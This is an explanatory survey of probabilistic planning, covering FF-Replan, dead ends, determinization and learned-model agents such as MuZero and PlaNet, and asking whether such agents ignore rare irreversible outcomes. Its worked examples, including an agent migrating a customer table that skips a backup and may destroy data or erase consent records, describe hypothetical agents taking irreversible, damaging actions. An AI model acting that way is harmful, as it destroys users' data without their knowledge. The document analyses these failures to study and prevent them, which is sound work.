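# Planning on the Expected Outcome: Do Learned-Model and Language-Model Agents Ignore Rare Irreversible Results?

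## What does it mean to plan on the expected outcome?

In artificial intelligence, an automated planner takes a description of the current situation, the available actions and a goal, and works out a sequence of actions that leads to the goal before an agent acts. The easiest version of the problem assumes that every action has exactly one result, as when a program finds a route on a map with no traffic. In other versions, actions can fail or have unintended results, and a planner that considers every possible result of every action soon has too many cases to work through. Planning on the expected outcome avoids this problem by assuming that each action will have its usual result and making a new plan when something else happens.

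"Expected" has two meanings here. In ordinary speech, the expected outcome is the result people anticipate. In probability theory, an expected value is the average of all possible results, weighted by probability, so a rare but very harmful result still makes the average worse. Planning on the expected outcome uses the ordinary meaning, but plans are usually judged by their expected cost, which uses the mathematical one. The difference hardly matters when rare results do little harm.

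### The full model and the shortcut

The standard mathematical model of acting under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, which came out of operations research in the 1950s. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, give the goal-directed version six parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state for every state and action, a cost for each action, a start state and a set of goal states. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, whatever path led there. A solution is a policy, that is, a rule that names an action for every state, and the best policy has the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal. That lowest cost, written V*, satisfies an equation:

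$$V^*(s) = \min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The cost of being in state *s* is the cost *C* of the best action there, plus the average cost of the states *s'* that action may lead to, weighted by their probabilities *T*. A result with a one in two hundred chance still changes the sum if the state it leads to is bad enough.

An outcome is one of the possible results of an action, together with its probability. In the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Representation and Acting*, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) point to statistics of past observations as a source for these probabilities. Such statistics can be unreliable for rare outcomes, because an outcome with probability 0.005 has a 61% chance of never occurring in the first hundred tries.

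Solving the equation exactly is often infeasible because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe the situation. Thirty yes-or-no facts already make more than a billion states. Determinization avoids this problem by replacing each action that has several possible outcomes with actions that have only one. The result is a classical planning problem, for which very fast software exists. The nominal outcome is the single result the planner assumes an action will have, usually the intended, most likely or average one.

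Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe two ways of doing this. Most-likely-outcome determinization, which they call single-outcome determinization, keeps only the most probable outcome of each action and discards the probabilities. They also mention keeping the outcome that makes the most new facts true, but warn that for any such rule it is easy to design a problem on which the planner does badly. All-outcomes determinization turns each possible outcome into a separate action with a certain result, and the planner may choose freely among these actions. If any plan has some chance of reaching the goal, however small, the all-outcomes version of the problem contains a plan that reaches it. But because the planner ignores probabilities, it rates a plan that works one time in a thousand as highly as one that nearly always works.

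Either way, the agent eventually reaches a state that its plan did not include. It then replans from that state, normally with the same determinized model. FF-Replan, the planner that Yoon and colleagues describe, worked this way and won the first international competition in probabilistic planning in 2004. Often the worst result is some wasted effort. *POrTAL* (2025), a paper on planning under uncertainty, describes a robot looking for a cup that may be on a desk or on a kitchen table on the way to the desk. The best plan is to check the table in passing. FF-Replan generally sends the robot to the desk first, then back to the table if the cup is not there.

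Replanning rests on two assumptions, though. The first is that the agent can safely stop and think wherever it lands. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a sidewalk that slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. If the planner's model leaves out sliding, the robot may have to replan in traffic. The second assumption is that the agent can still reach the goal.

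### Dead ends, and damage that does not stop the agent

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which every policy has zero probability of reaching the goal. The paper notes that the usual goal-directed model rules out such states because it requires some policy that reaches the goal with certainty from everywhere, so the model cannot represent an aeroplane that may crash in a storm.

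A planner can account for dead ends by giving them either a finite or an infinite penalty. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate the finite case with someone who holds an expensive ticket to a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time and a regular flight with a connection might not, but missing the concert costs no more than the ticket, so the regular flight is the sensible choice. For a climb of Mount Everest, they treat the penalty as infinite. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so the planner can't rank policies by that measure. It has to find the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then compare costs only among those.

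A small problem from the same paper shows how the best choice depends on the penalty for a dead end. One action costs 1 and has an equal chance of reaching the goal or a dead end. Another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. If the penalty is 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3. The safe action is better if the penalty is higher than 4, and the risky one is better if it is lower.

An irreversible outcome is a result that the agent cannot undo with the means it has. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, count damage as reversible if anyone can repair it, so marks on a wall are reversible even when the robot needs a person to repaint it. For an agent deciding alone whether to act, a more useful test is whether it can undo the result itself, because help may never come. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in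 *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint on AI agents that operate software tools, say that exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has already seen, received or acted on the change. A message that a customer has received fails the last condition, even with good backups.

Reversible actions also differ in how much they cost to undo. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, calculate these costs for a shopping agent. The agent can undo adding an item to its cart at a cost of 1. After it places the order, getting the item back into the cart costs at least 3 if the item has not shipped and at least 12 if it has, because returning goods is expensive and the agent must then find the item and add it again. Adding can fail any number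 of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

Dead ends and irreversible outcomes overlap, but an irreversible outcome doesn't always block the goal. A robot that breaks a vase on its way to the door can still get to the door. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects that prevent an agent from finishing its task are relatively easy to identify, whereas those that let it finish are typically hard to identify at design time. The difference is greater for an agent that replans. A dead end shows up as a failure, but damage outside what the plan tracks gives the agent no signal to replan, so it completes the task and counts it as a success.

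### An example: migrating a customer table

Suppose an agent must convert every record in a company's customer table to a new format. Each action takes one step. The agent can convert the table in place. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.97, leaves the table unchanged with probability 0.025, and destroys the data with probability 0.005. Alternatively, the agent can copy the table first, which takes one extra step. If an attempt then destroys the data, the agent restores the copy in one step and tries again. The figures are invented, and they assume that copying and restoring always work.

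Under most-likely-outcome determinization, every attempt succeeds. Converting in place takes one step and backing up first takes two, so the planner converts in place. All-outcomes determinization splits the attempt into three actions, each with a certain result: one converts the table, one does nothing and one destroys the data. The shortest plan is the single action that converts the table, so the planner again skips the backup.

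The full calculation needs a price for losing the data, say 1,000 steps. Let *V* be the expected cost of converting in place. The agent pays 1 for the attempt, faces *V* again after a harmless failure, and pays 1,000 if the data are gone:

$$V = 1 + 0.025\,V + 0.005 \times 1000$$

Solving for *V* gives 1.03 + 0.00513 × 1,000 = 6.15 steps. The 1.03 is the average number of attempts. The 0.00513 is the probability that the job ends in a loss, slightly above 0.005 because each retry runs the risk again. With a backup in hand, let *W* be the expected cost of what remains. A destructive attempt now costs one step for the restore, and the agent then faces *W* again:

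$$W = 1 + 0.025\,W + 0.005\,(1 + W)$$

This gives *W* = 1.04, and the copy itself brings the total to 2.04.

| What the planner takes into account | Convert in place | Back up first |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome only | 1 | 2 |
| All outcomes, free choice among them | 1 | 2 |
| All outcomes with their probabilities, loss worth 1,000 steps | 6.15 | 2.04 |

Making the backup is better when losing the table counts as more than about 197 steps. Below that, converting in place is the right decision. If the company could rebuild the table from another source in 50 steps, converting in place would take 1.28 steps on average, and a determinized planner would have found the best plan with far less work. But if the loss counts as a million steps, converting in place averages more than 5,000, and both determinizations still choose it because their calculation leaves out the size of the loss.

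Replanning also doesn't help after a destructive attempt, because there is nothing left to plan. Yoon and colleagues note that the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan stops selecting actions once it enters a dead end. After a harmless failure, the agent replans, arrives at the same plan and correctly tries again. (Issuing the same or a similar action again after a failure is a retry, the simplest form of replanning.) Five out of six failed attempts are harmless, so an agent that works this way will mostly see replanning succeed.

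Choosing a worse nominal outcome doesn't solve the problem either. If the planner assumes that every attempt destroys the data, it finds no plan, because even with a backup each attempt leads only to a restore and another attempt.

Suppose instead that the rare outcome converts the table but erases the column recording which customers have agreed to be contacted, and that the goal mentions only the new format. Every run now reaches the goal, in 1.03 steps on average, and backing up first raises the average to 2.03 steps without making the goal any more likely. Even a planner that solved the full model exactly, with every probability correct, would convert in place. Better probabilities fix the original example, but here someone has to specify how bad it is to lose the column, and the agent has to check for the loss before it can restore anything.

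### Agents without a determinized model

FF-Replan's designers simplified its model on purpose, knowing what they were giving up. For many newer agents, nobody makes that choice explicitly. A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict what its actions will do. A learned-model agent is a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, that trains a world model from its experience and plans with it. A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop, calling tools such as a database client and reading their results. Its world model, so far as it has one, is the language model itself.

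Such agents may still behave as if they had a determinized model. A network that predicts a single next state for each action has a nominal outcome built in. A language model in effect has one too if it writes a plan assuming that each command will work and reissues the command when it gets an error. The migration example makes this behavior testable. An agent that weighs outcomes will start making backups once the loss is equivalent to more than about 197 steps, whereas an agent that plans on the nominal outcome will convert the table in place however large the loss. How closely learned-model and language-model agents resemble the agent that plans on the nominal outcome is an empirical question, and the natural place to start is the record of planners that determinized deliberately.

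## When did planning on one outcome and replanning work, and when did it fail?

FF-Replan's win in 2004 was a surprise because it discarded the probabilities before planning, while most of the other entrants worked on the full Markov decision process. Yoon and colleagues, who published the first technical account of the method in 2007, acknowledged its "strawman nature" and hoped the paper would soon lead to something better.

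In the competition, a server sent each planner a start state and a goal, then responded to each action by drawing one of its outcomes at random and sending back the new state. Each planner had 15 minutes per problem to complete up to 30 trials. The organizers scored planners on the share of trials that reached the goal and on the average number of actions in the successful ones. The problem descriptions listed every outcome with its exact probability, so no entrant had to estimate the risks, and FF-Replan's failures came from its method rather than from poor data.

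### How FF-Replan worked

FF, short for Fast-Forward, is a classical planner. Lang and Toussaint (2010), in *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules*, explain that it guides its search with a simplified problem in which no action ever makes a true fact false. FF-Replan used it like this:

1. Before acting, FF-Replan determinizes the problem once and records which original action each new action came from.
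2. It gives the determinized problem to FF, which returns a fixed sequence of actions.
3. It simulates that sequence and stores each state the plan should pass through, together with the action planned for it, in a table.
4. It carries out the actions one at a time and looks up each new state in the table.
5. If the state is missing from the table, it calls FF again from there and adds the new plan to the table. It continues in this way until it reaches the goal.

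FF-Replan determinizes the problem only once, so after a flat tire it plans the rest of the drive as if no more tires will go flat. Yoon and colleagues mention adapting the determinization during execution as a possible improvement.

The competition's server also waited while FF computed a new plan. Jiménez, Coles and Smith point out in *Planning in probabilistic domains using a deterministic numeric planner* that some settings don't allow that delay, whereas a planner with a full policy computed beforehand already has its next action.

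Planners still use parts of the method. According to Lang and Toussaint, many competitors in 2008 extended FF-Replan to take probabilities into account. Before acting, the winner, RFF, used FF to build a policy with a low probability of failing. *POrTAL*, published in December 2025, describes a robot planner that samples determinized versions of its problem, solves each with a classical planner and adds the plans to a search tree. It then gives priority to the points in the tree where an observation could invalidate a plan. Given the same limited computing time, it generally reached the goal in fewer steps than FF-Replan. That result isn't evidence about rare accidents, because POrTAL assumes that every action has one certain result and that the robot is uncertain only about things like where a cup is.

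### The 2004 results

The version of FF-Replan that won the competition used most-likely-outcome determinization. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems. The table shows how many of the 30 trials reached the goal.

| Problem | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FF-Replan, all outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (9 problems) | 30 on seven, 0 on two | 30 on all nine | 30 on all nine |
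| Boxworld (5 problems) | 30 on all five | 30 on all five | 30 on all five |
| Tire problem, help available | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tire problem, no help | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Towers of Hanoi with risky moves | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Filing | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| ztravel | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In Blocksworld, a gripper stacks blocks into a tower and sometimes drops one on the table. In Boxworld, a truck makes deliveries and occasionally drives to the wrong city. Neither accident does lasting damage, since the gripper can pick the block up again and the truck can drive on. The intended result is also always the most likely one, so most-likely-outcome determinization keeps it. The planner that matched the all-outcomes version on all 14 problems used hand-written advice about how to solve them.

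Yoon and colleagues attribute the two Blocksworld failures mainly to FF being too slow on some of the larger problems. Their best explanation for why the all-outcomes version was faster is that it treats accidentally dropping a block as a separate action the planner may choose. Dropping a block puts it on the table in one step instead of two, which would let the planner find plans sooner.

The two tire problems make the most useful comparison. In both, the agent drives to a destination with a small chance of a flat tire. In one, it can call a roadside service for a spare, at a penalty. In the other, it can choose between two routes, only one of which has spare tires along the way, and a flat tire without a spare is a dead end. Both versions of FF-Replan ignored flat tires in both problems. One deleted the outcome from its model, and the other treated it as an option it never had a reason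 to choose. This did little harm when the agent could call for help, and both versions succeeded in all 30 trials. When it couldn't, they succeeded in only 7, while another planner reached the goal in all 30, so FF-Replan's failures were avoidable.

In the exploding-blocks version of Blocksworld, a block may detonate when the gripper puts it down and destroy whatever is underneath. Losing the table or a block that the goal requires is a dead end. The best strategy is to detonate each block first, by repeatedly putting it down on a block that the goal doesn't need, and then build the tower. In a model where blocks never explode, those extra steps are wasted, like the backup in the customer-table example.

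Yet the planners that did reason about probabilities scored 0 on this problem. Yoon and colleagues take this to mean that such planners were not yet good enough for it. The scores are too low to rank the planners, because one that succeeds one time in twenty would still score 0 out of 30 about a fifth of the time. The paper also reports the results inconsistently. According to its text, only the all-outcomes version had any success, but its table lists three successes for the most-likely-outcome version.

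In the Towers of Hanoi problem, the agent can move two disks at once, but doing so carries a greater risk of a dead end. Neither version of FF-Replan did as well on this problem as the best entrant.

The filing problem is hard for a different reason. The agent must put each file in the folder for its type, but the type is random until the agent looks, and every type is equally likely. With more than two types, any single guess is usually wrong, and the agent must replan after each wrong guess. The reported times suggest that both versions ran out of time. The most-likely-outcome version averaged 60 seconds over its 14 successes and the all-outcomes version averaged 29 seconds over its 29, so each version's successes took about 840 of the 900 seconds allowed.

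In the ztravel problem, about transporting people by plane, most-likely-outcome determinization fails because it ignores a rare good result, the reverse of the usual pattern. Each action takes effect only after a separate "complete" action, which has a very small chance of success. A failed attempt uses only one step, so the planner just needs to keep trying. But "complete" most often does nothing, so most-likely-outcome determinization turns it into an action with no effect, and the determinized problem has no plan. The all-outcomes version keeps the rare success as a separate action, repeats it until it works and solves all 30 trials.

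### The 2006 results

*Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (Bonet and Givan, 2006) lists four teams, and FF-Replan is not among them. Yoon and colleagues ran FF-Replan on the competition's problems, 15 in each of nine domains. The all-outcomes version had the highest success rate in five domains and the second highest in the other four. It beat the official winner, FPG, in every domain except one about scheduling packets.

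The most-likely-outcome version solved nothing in three domains where the all-outcomes version succeeded in 51% to 71% of trials. In a new version of the air-travel problem, it succeeded in 7% of trials, compared with 100% for the all-outcomes version. In the scheduling domain, the goal requires some kinds of packet that arrive very rarely. These packets presumably never arrive in a model that keeps only the most likely arrivals, so the planner has the same trouble as in ztravel.

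Dead ends seemed to matter less than they had in 2004. The all-outcomes version of FF-Replan succeeded in 52% of the exploding-blocks trials and 82% of the tire trials. Yoon and colleagues found that the new exploding-blocks problems were much easier, because ignoring the explosions did less harm. Many of the tire problems didn't need a careful choice of route, and in those that did, FF-Replan seems to have been lucky. Yoon and colleagues conclude that FF-Replan did so well because most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of probabilistic planning. The organizers of the 2004 competition had similarly concluded that adding random failures to a deterministic problem was not enough to make it interesting, because plain replanning handled such problems well.

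Success rates also don't measure how many actions a planner wastes. In Pitchcatch, a domain about catching particular kinds of ball, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan averaged 588 actions in its successful trials, against 20 for FPG. The averages aren't strictly comparable because FF-Replan succeeded in more than twice as many trials, and the extra ones may have been harder. Still, Yoon and colleagues describe FF-Replan's plans in this domain as apparently far from optimal.

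All-outcomes determinization can easily waste effort by retrying an unlikely action. Suppose an agent can leave a room through a jammed door that opens one time in a thousand, or by a staircase that takes five steps. The all-outcomes model contains a one-step plan through the door. When the door stays shut, the agent is still in a state that the plan covers, so it pushes again, a thousand times on average. Nothing irreversible happens, and a competition would count the trial as a success if the agent got out in time.

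### When a planner needs the probabilities

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out to characterize the problems on which a determinizing planner loses crucial information and does worse than a planner that keeps the probabilities. They called such problems "probabilistically interesting". Their conditions, as the blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarizes them, are:

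- There is more than one path from the start to the goal. With only one path, any planner that finds a path does equally well.
- The agent's choice of action affects the chance of taking each path. If only luck separates the paths, a better planner has no advantage.
- There is a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially. Somewhere on the way to the goal, the agent has a choice between two actions that both have some chance of leading there, and one of them is more likely to end in the dead end.

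The word "trivially" excludes actions that can never lead to the goal. A determinized plan for reaching the library won't include jumping into a volcano, because no outcome of that action helps. The dangerous actions are those that usually work but occasionally have an irreversible bad result.

Little and Thiebaux's "climber" example shows this with very few actions. Someone is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, people nearby will certainly put it back. Climbing down without it has a 40% chance of a fatal fall.

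Most-likely-outcome determinization keeps only the 60% outcome, so climbing down without help becomes a safe one-step plan. Calling for help takes at least two steps, since the climber still has to come down the ladder, so the planner chooses to climb down without help. All-outcomes determinization leads to the same choice when the planner looks for the shortest plan, because it can pick the successful outcome of the climb. The climber then dies on the first action 40% of the time, and replanning cannot help.

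The full calculation needs a penalty for death, *D*, measured in steps. Climbing down alone then has an expected total of 1 + 0.4*D* steps, and calling for help takes 2. Help is better whenever *D* is more than 2.5 steps, which is far below the penalty almost anyone would choose, yet both determinizations get the decision wrong.

Now suppose the probabilities are the same, but a failed climb leaves the person on the roof, unhurt and able to try again. Climbing then takes 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 attempts on average, which is better than two steps, so FF-Replan's plan is the right one.

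A planner that keeps just the most likely outcome climbs down only when success is more likely than a fall, so it calls for help if the chance of dying is 60%. The all-outcomes planner climbs down even if that chance is 99%.

A third determinization solves the problem. It also turns every outcome into a separate action, but it gives each one a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. A certain outcome has a penalty of 0 and a successful climb has a penalty of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, so the planner chooses to call for help. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one most likely to go entirely as planned.

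Jiménez and colleagues tested this idea on six domains, including several from the 2006 competition. They ran one planner in two settings, one that minimized the logarithmic cost and one that took the first plan it found. Minimizing the cost generally solved more problems and needed fewer actions, up to ten times fewer on some problems in one domain. It solved fewer problems in the air-travel domain, where planning was already slow and the extra optimization used up the time. In the tire domain, neither setting consistently solved more problems.

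The logarithmic cost has its own weakness because it reflects how likely a surprise is but not how bad it would be. Suppose one way down from a roof works 90% of the time and is otherwise fatal, while another works 50% of the time and otherwise leaves the person on the roof. The costs are 0.11 and 0.69, so the planner chooses the first, which kills one person in ten. Repeating the second until it worked would get everyone down safely, in two tries on average.

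The conditions for an interesting problem therefore help show where the fault matters, but they don't predict scores. At least one determinization solves climber, although the problem meets all three conditions. The 2006 tire problems had avoidable dead ends, and FF-Replan still succeeded in 82% of trials. Lang and Toussaint expect FF-Replan to be less suitable where the probability of reaching a dead end is "non-negligible" and a good policy depends on the outcome probabilities. But the most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan failed on ztravel, where a failed attempt did no damage, so replanning can fail even without dead ends.

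### A checklist for harmless replanning

Together, the competition results and the climber example give three conditions under which an agent can plan on one outcome and replan without lasting harm or much wasted effort.

- There are no avoidable dead ends. Jiménez and colleagues make a similar point when they write that replanning can be sufficient if the effects of actions are easily reversible. Dead ends that no policy can avoid don't count against a replanner, but only if the agent has to attempt the task. An agent that may decline it or ask a person has another option, and some "unavoidable" dead ends then become avoidable. The competitions also recorded only whether a trial reached the goal and how many actions it took. Where other damage matters, the condition has to cover every irreversible outcome.

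- The intended result is common. An action that works with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average if failures change nothing, which is 1.1 attempts at 90% and 100 at 1%. Yoon and colleagues expect the all-outcomes version to do well when the desired effect is quite likely. When it is rare, the most-likely-outcome version may find no plan, and the all-outcomes version may keep trying for a lucky result when a slower route would be quicker on average.

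- The agent sees the whole new state after every action. The competition's server always sent it, so FF-Replan never had to find out whether an action had worked. Outside the competition, an agent may have to check for itself. Imagine the Boxworld truck without any way to tell which city it has reached. If it takes a wrong turn, it assumes that it has arrived and carries on with the plan, which tells it to unload. The wrong turn was harmless when the truck could notice it and drive on, but now the parcels are in the wrong city and nothing triggers a new plan.

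## Do agents that plan with a learned model miss rare outcomes?

FF-Replan and its competitors received every outcome and its exact probability, and determinization discarded some of that information. An agent that plans with a learned model does not receive this information. It records what happens after each of its actions, trains a neural network on those records to predict what will happen next, and then looks for actions with good predicted results. It can miss a rare outcome because the network never learned it, or because the planner ignores it even though the network predicts it correctly.

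These agents miss rare outcomes in four main ways. Some predict the average next state. Some allow only one next state per action. Some copy whichever imagined or recorded attempt went best, even if it succeeded by luck. Others predict a range of outcomes but consider too few of them or give them too little weight. Small examples show how each of these can make an agent ignore an irreversible outcome when it plans. How often this happens is less clear, because researchers have mostly tested these agents on tasks with little or no randomness.

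### Predicting the average next state

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, describe the simplest way to learn a model: train a network to minimize the squared difference between the next state it predicts and the one the agent observes. If an action has several outcomes, the best prediction by this measure is their average. For a random outcome *X* and a single prediction *m*,

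$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-m)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \big(\mathbb{E}[X]-m\big)^2$$

The variance doesn't depend on *m*, so the error is smallest when *m* equals the average of *X*.

Suppose a robot walks along a ledge and will fall if it drifts more than 10 cm sideways. On each step it drifts 0 cm with probability 0.99 and 20 cm with probability 0.01. The average drift is 0.2 cm, so a planner that uses this average rates the step as safe. But the robot has a 1% chance of falling on each step and an 18% chance of falling during a 20-step walk. Replanning after each step doesn't help, because the robot nearly always hasn't drifted and gets the same prediction for the next step.

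Most-likely-outcome determinization would predict a drift of 0 cm and make the same mistake. The rare outcome does shift the average, but the size of the shift depends on how far the robot drifts, not on how much harm the drift does. A 20 cm drift over a cliff and a 20 cm drift across a carpet both give a prediction of 0.2 cm. The average can also be a state that never occurs, whereas a determinized planner assumes an outcome that can happen. If gusts push a drone one metre to the left or right of a pole with equal probability, the average path runs straight into the pole.

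In this approach, which control engineers call certainty equivalence, the planner replaces an uncertain quantity with a single best estimate and treats it as the truth. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the idea to the 1950s and uses it as the baseline for every problem in its chapter on reinforcement learning. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses the term "nominal trajectory" for the noise-free path that this kind of planning produces.

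*Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) gives the formula that separates this approach from the full calculation. Let *x* be the state an action would lead to without any disturbance, *d* the random disturbance and *J* the cost of everything that follows. In simplified notation, the two planners minimize

$$\text{full calculation: } \mathbb{E}_d\big[J(x+d)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{certainty equivalence: } J\big(x+\mathbb{E}[d]\big)$$

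If a fall has a penalty of 1,000 and a safe step has none, the full calculation gives an expected penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for one step on the ledge. Certainty equivalence gives 0, because it scores only the average state, 0.2 cm off the line, instead of averaging the penalties of the possible outcomes.

For some problems the two calculations lead to the same choice. If the cost is the square of the distance from a target, then

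$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x+d)^2\big] = \big(x+\mathbb{E}[d]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d)$$

and the variance adds the same amount to every action as long as no action makes the disturbance larger or smaller. A robot arm that follows a curve with small random errors is roughly in this situation. On the ledge, the cost jumps at 10 cm, so the size of the disturbance matters a great deal. Certainty equivalence remains common in robotics because it is easy to implement, fast and good enough in practice, according to *Particle MPC for Uncertain and Learning-Based Control* (2021).

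*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation* (Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents LatCo, an agent that controls simulated robot arms from camera images. Its network compresses each image into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and predicts a bell curve for each number in the next latent state. The simpler version of the planner uses only the centre of each curve, which discards the uncertainty the network predicted. Rybkin and colleagues explicitly describe this as treating the model as deterministic, and they expect it to work well in environments that are close to deterministic.

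They also describe a version that plans with both the centre and the width of the curves, which is better but wouldn't necessarily save the robot on the ledge. The drift has an average of 0.2 cm and a standard deviation of 1.99 cm. A bell curve with those two values puts the probability of drifting more than 10 cm at about 4 in 10 million. The true probability is 1 in 100, so the estimate is too low by a factor of more than 20,000, even though the average and standard deviation are exactly right. A network that predicts latent states instead of centimetres could avoid this problem if it learned a latent space where "on the ledge" and "fallen" lie close together, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

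### One internal state for each action

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari video games by planning with its own model. One network turns the current observation into an internal state. A second uses that state and an action to predict the next internal state, rather than the next board position or screen. A third estimates which actions are promising and how much reward will follow, known as the value. MuZero uses these networks to build a search tree of possible action sequences, concentrating on the promising branches.

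In MuZero's model, each action leads to exactly one next internal state, as in most-likely-outcome determinization. But MuZero learns states that give good predictions of rewards, values and moves, so a state doesn't have to represent one particular outcome. The predicted value after a step on the ledge can therefore be close to the average value of the outcomes that followed such steps in training. If the training data contained enough falls, MuZero could estimate the risk roughly correctly.

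MuZero's search can't represent a plan that depends on which outcome occurs. In the customer table example, with a loss counted as 1,000 steps and the harmless failures left out, the best plan is to copy the table, convert it, and restore the copy only if the conversion destroys the data. This plan averages about 2.01 steps. But MuZero's tree has a single state after "convert", so each branch must either always restore the copy or never restore it. Copying, converting and never restoring comes to 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 steps, where 5 is the expected loss, while converting without a copy comes to 6. The search therefore favors skipping the copy, because it can't plan to restore it only when needed.

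In practice the problem may be smaller, because MuZero searches again after every real action. Its value estimates also come from games in which it reacted to what happened, so it could learn from experience that states with a fallback option turn out better. But those estimates may be unreliable. *λ-models* (2023) describes a small artificial problem with adjustable randomness, in which the learned models were too limited to represent the problem exactly. IterVAML, a different method, learned the values best at every level of randomness, and the paper concludes that MuZero's way of learning values is flawed in stochastic environments.

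Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022) extended MuZero to random outcomes in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*. In a blog post with the same title, Schrittwieser explains that Stochastic MuZero splits each step in two. The action first leads, with certainty, to an "afterstate", such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the next roll of the dice. A chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state. The search tree alternates between points where the agent chooses an action and points where the planner samples a chance outcome according to its learned probability. The agent isn't told what the chance outcomes are, so a network learns them during training from what happened next.

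The learned outcomes match the games well. In Go, which has no randomness, the model learned a single outcome. In backgammon it learned 21, the number of distinct rolls of two dice.

In the puzzle game 2048, a player slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones, and a new tile appears in a random place after each move. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports an average score of about 510,000 points for Stochastic MuZero. HyperAI, a website that lists results from papers, gives rounded averages of 300,000 for MuZero and 500,000 for both Stochastic MuZero and AlphaZero, an older program that plans with an exact simulator of the game. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg. Schrittwieser says that GNUbg searched several million positions on average and that Stochastic MuZero needed far fewer.

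Other researchers found a smaller advantage. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of MuZero-style programs, includes two versions of 2048 with different amounts of randomness. Stochastic MuZero was only marginally better than MuZero, and its performance began to decline as the randomness increased. The two results may differ because the programs trained for different lengths of time or at different scales.

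An opponent can also count as a source of random outcomes. Ozair and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, treated the opponent in chess as part of the environment, so that a single move could lead to many positions. A model that predicts one next state per move can account for only one reply. The paper's planner, which searches over several possible replies, significantly outperformed a version of MuZero that learned from recorded games.

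These experiments show that representing several outcomes helps when surprises are frequent, but they are weaker evidence about rare accidents. The least likely roll in backgammon has a probability of 1/36, or 2.8%, and the agents see it many times in training. To plan around an accident that has a probability of 0.5% and rarely appears in the training data, Stochastic MuZero would first have to learn a separate chance outcome for it.

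### Choosing the luckiest run

A planner that samples outcomes from a model and keeps the best one can choose badly even if the model's probabilities are perfect. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.1. If the planner generates 200 plans that all start with the gamble and simulates each once, there is an 87% chance that at least one wins. That plan scores 10, so a planner that picks the highest score will choose the gamble.

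The mistake resembles all-outcomes determinization, where the planner chooses its preferred outcome along with the action. But a sampling planner has to find the lucky outcome by chance, so a longer search makes the error more likely. With 10 samples of the gamble, it would make the error only about 10% of the time.

Some planners reduce this risk by averaging over a group of good candidates. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) presents PlaNet, which was built to control simulated robots from images. PlaNet uses the cross-entropy method, which generates many random action sequences, scores them, keeps the best group, generates new candidates similar to that group and repeats. Hafner and colleagues found that one simulated run was enough to score each sequence, which left more computing time for trying other sequences.

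Now suppose such a planner has 1,000 candidates, 500 that gamble and 500 that take the sure reward, and keeps the best 100. About 5 of the gambles win, so the best 100 contain about 5 gambles and 95 sure rewards. The next round of candidates therefore moves towards the sure reward, which is correct.

The same procedure fails when the rare outcome is a disaster. Suppose a route along the ledge earns 10 but has a 1% chance of a fall that scores −1,000, while a detour always earns 9. The ledge route is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1 on average. But about 495 of the 500 ledge candidates score 10 and beat every detour, so the best 100 all take the ledge and the falls are discarded. Keeping a larger group reduces the error from rare jackpots but hardly helps with rare disasters, because almost every sample avoids the disaster.

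Some agents learn this habit from recorded attempts at a task, without simulating outcomes. A return-conditioned agent learns which actions people or programs took in attempts that ended with a given total reward, or return. When someone asks it for a high return, it takes the actions that usually came before such a return in the recordings. Decision Transformer is the best-known example. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that recorded attempts can reach a high return through luck, and that the agent then learns to copy the gamble.

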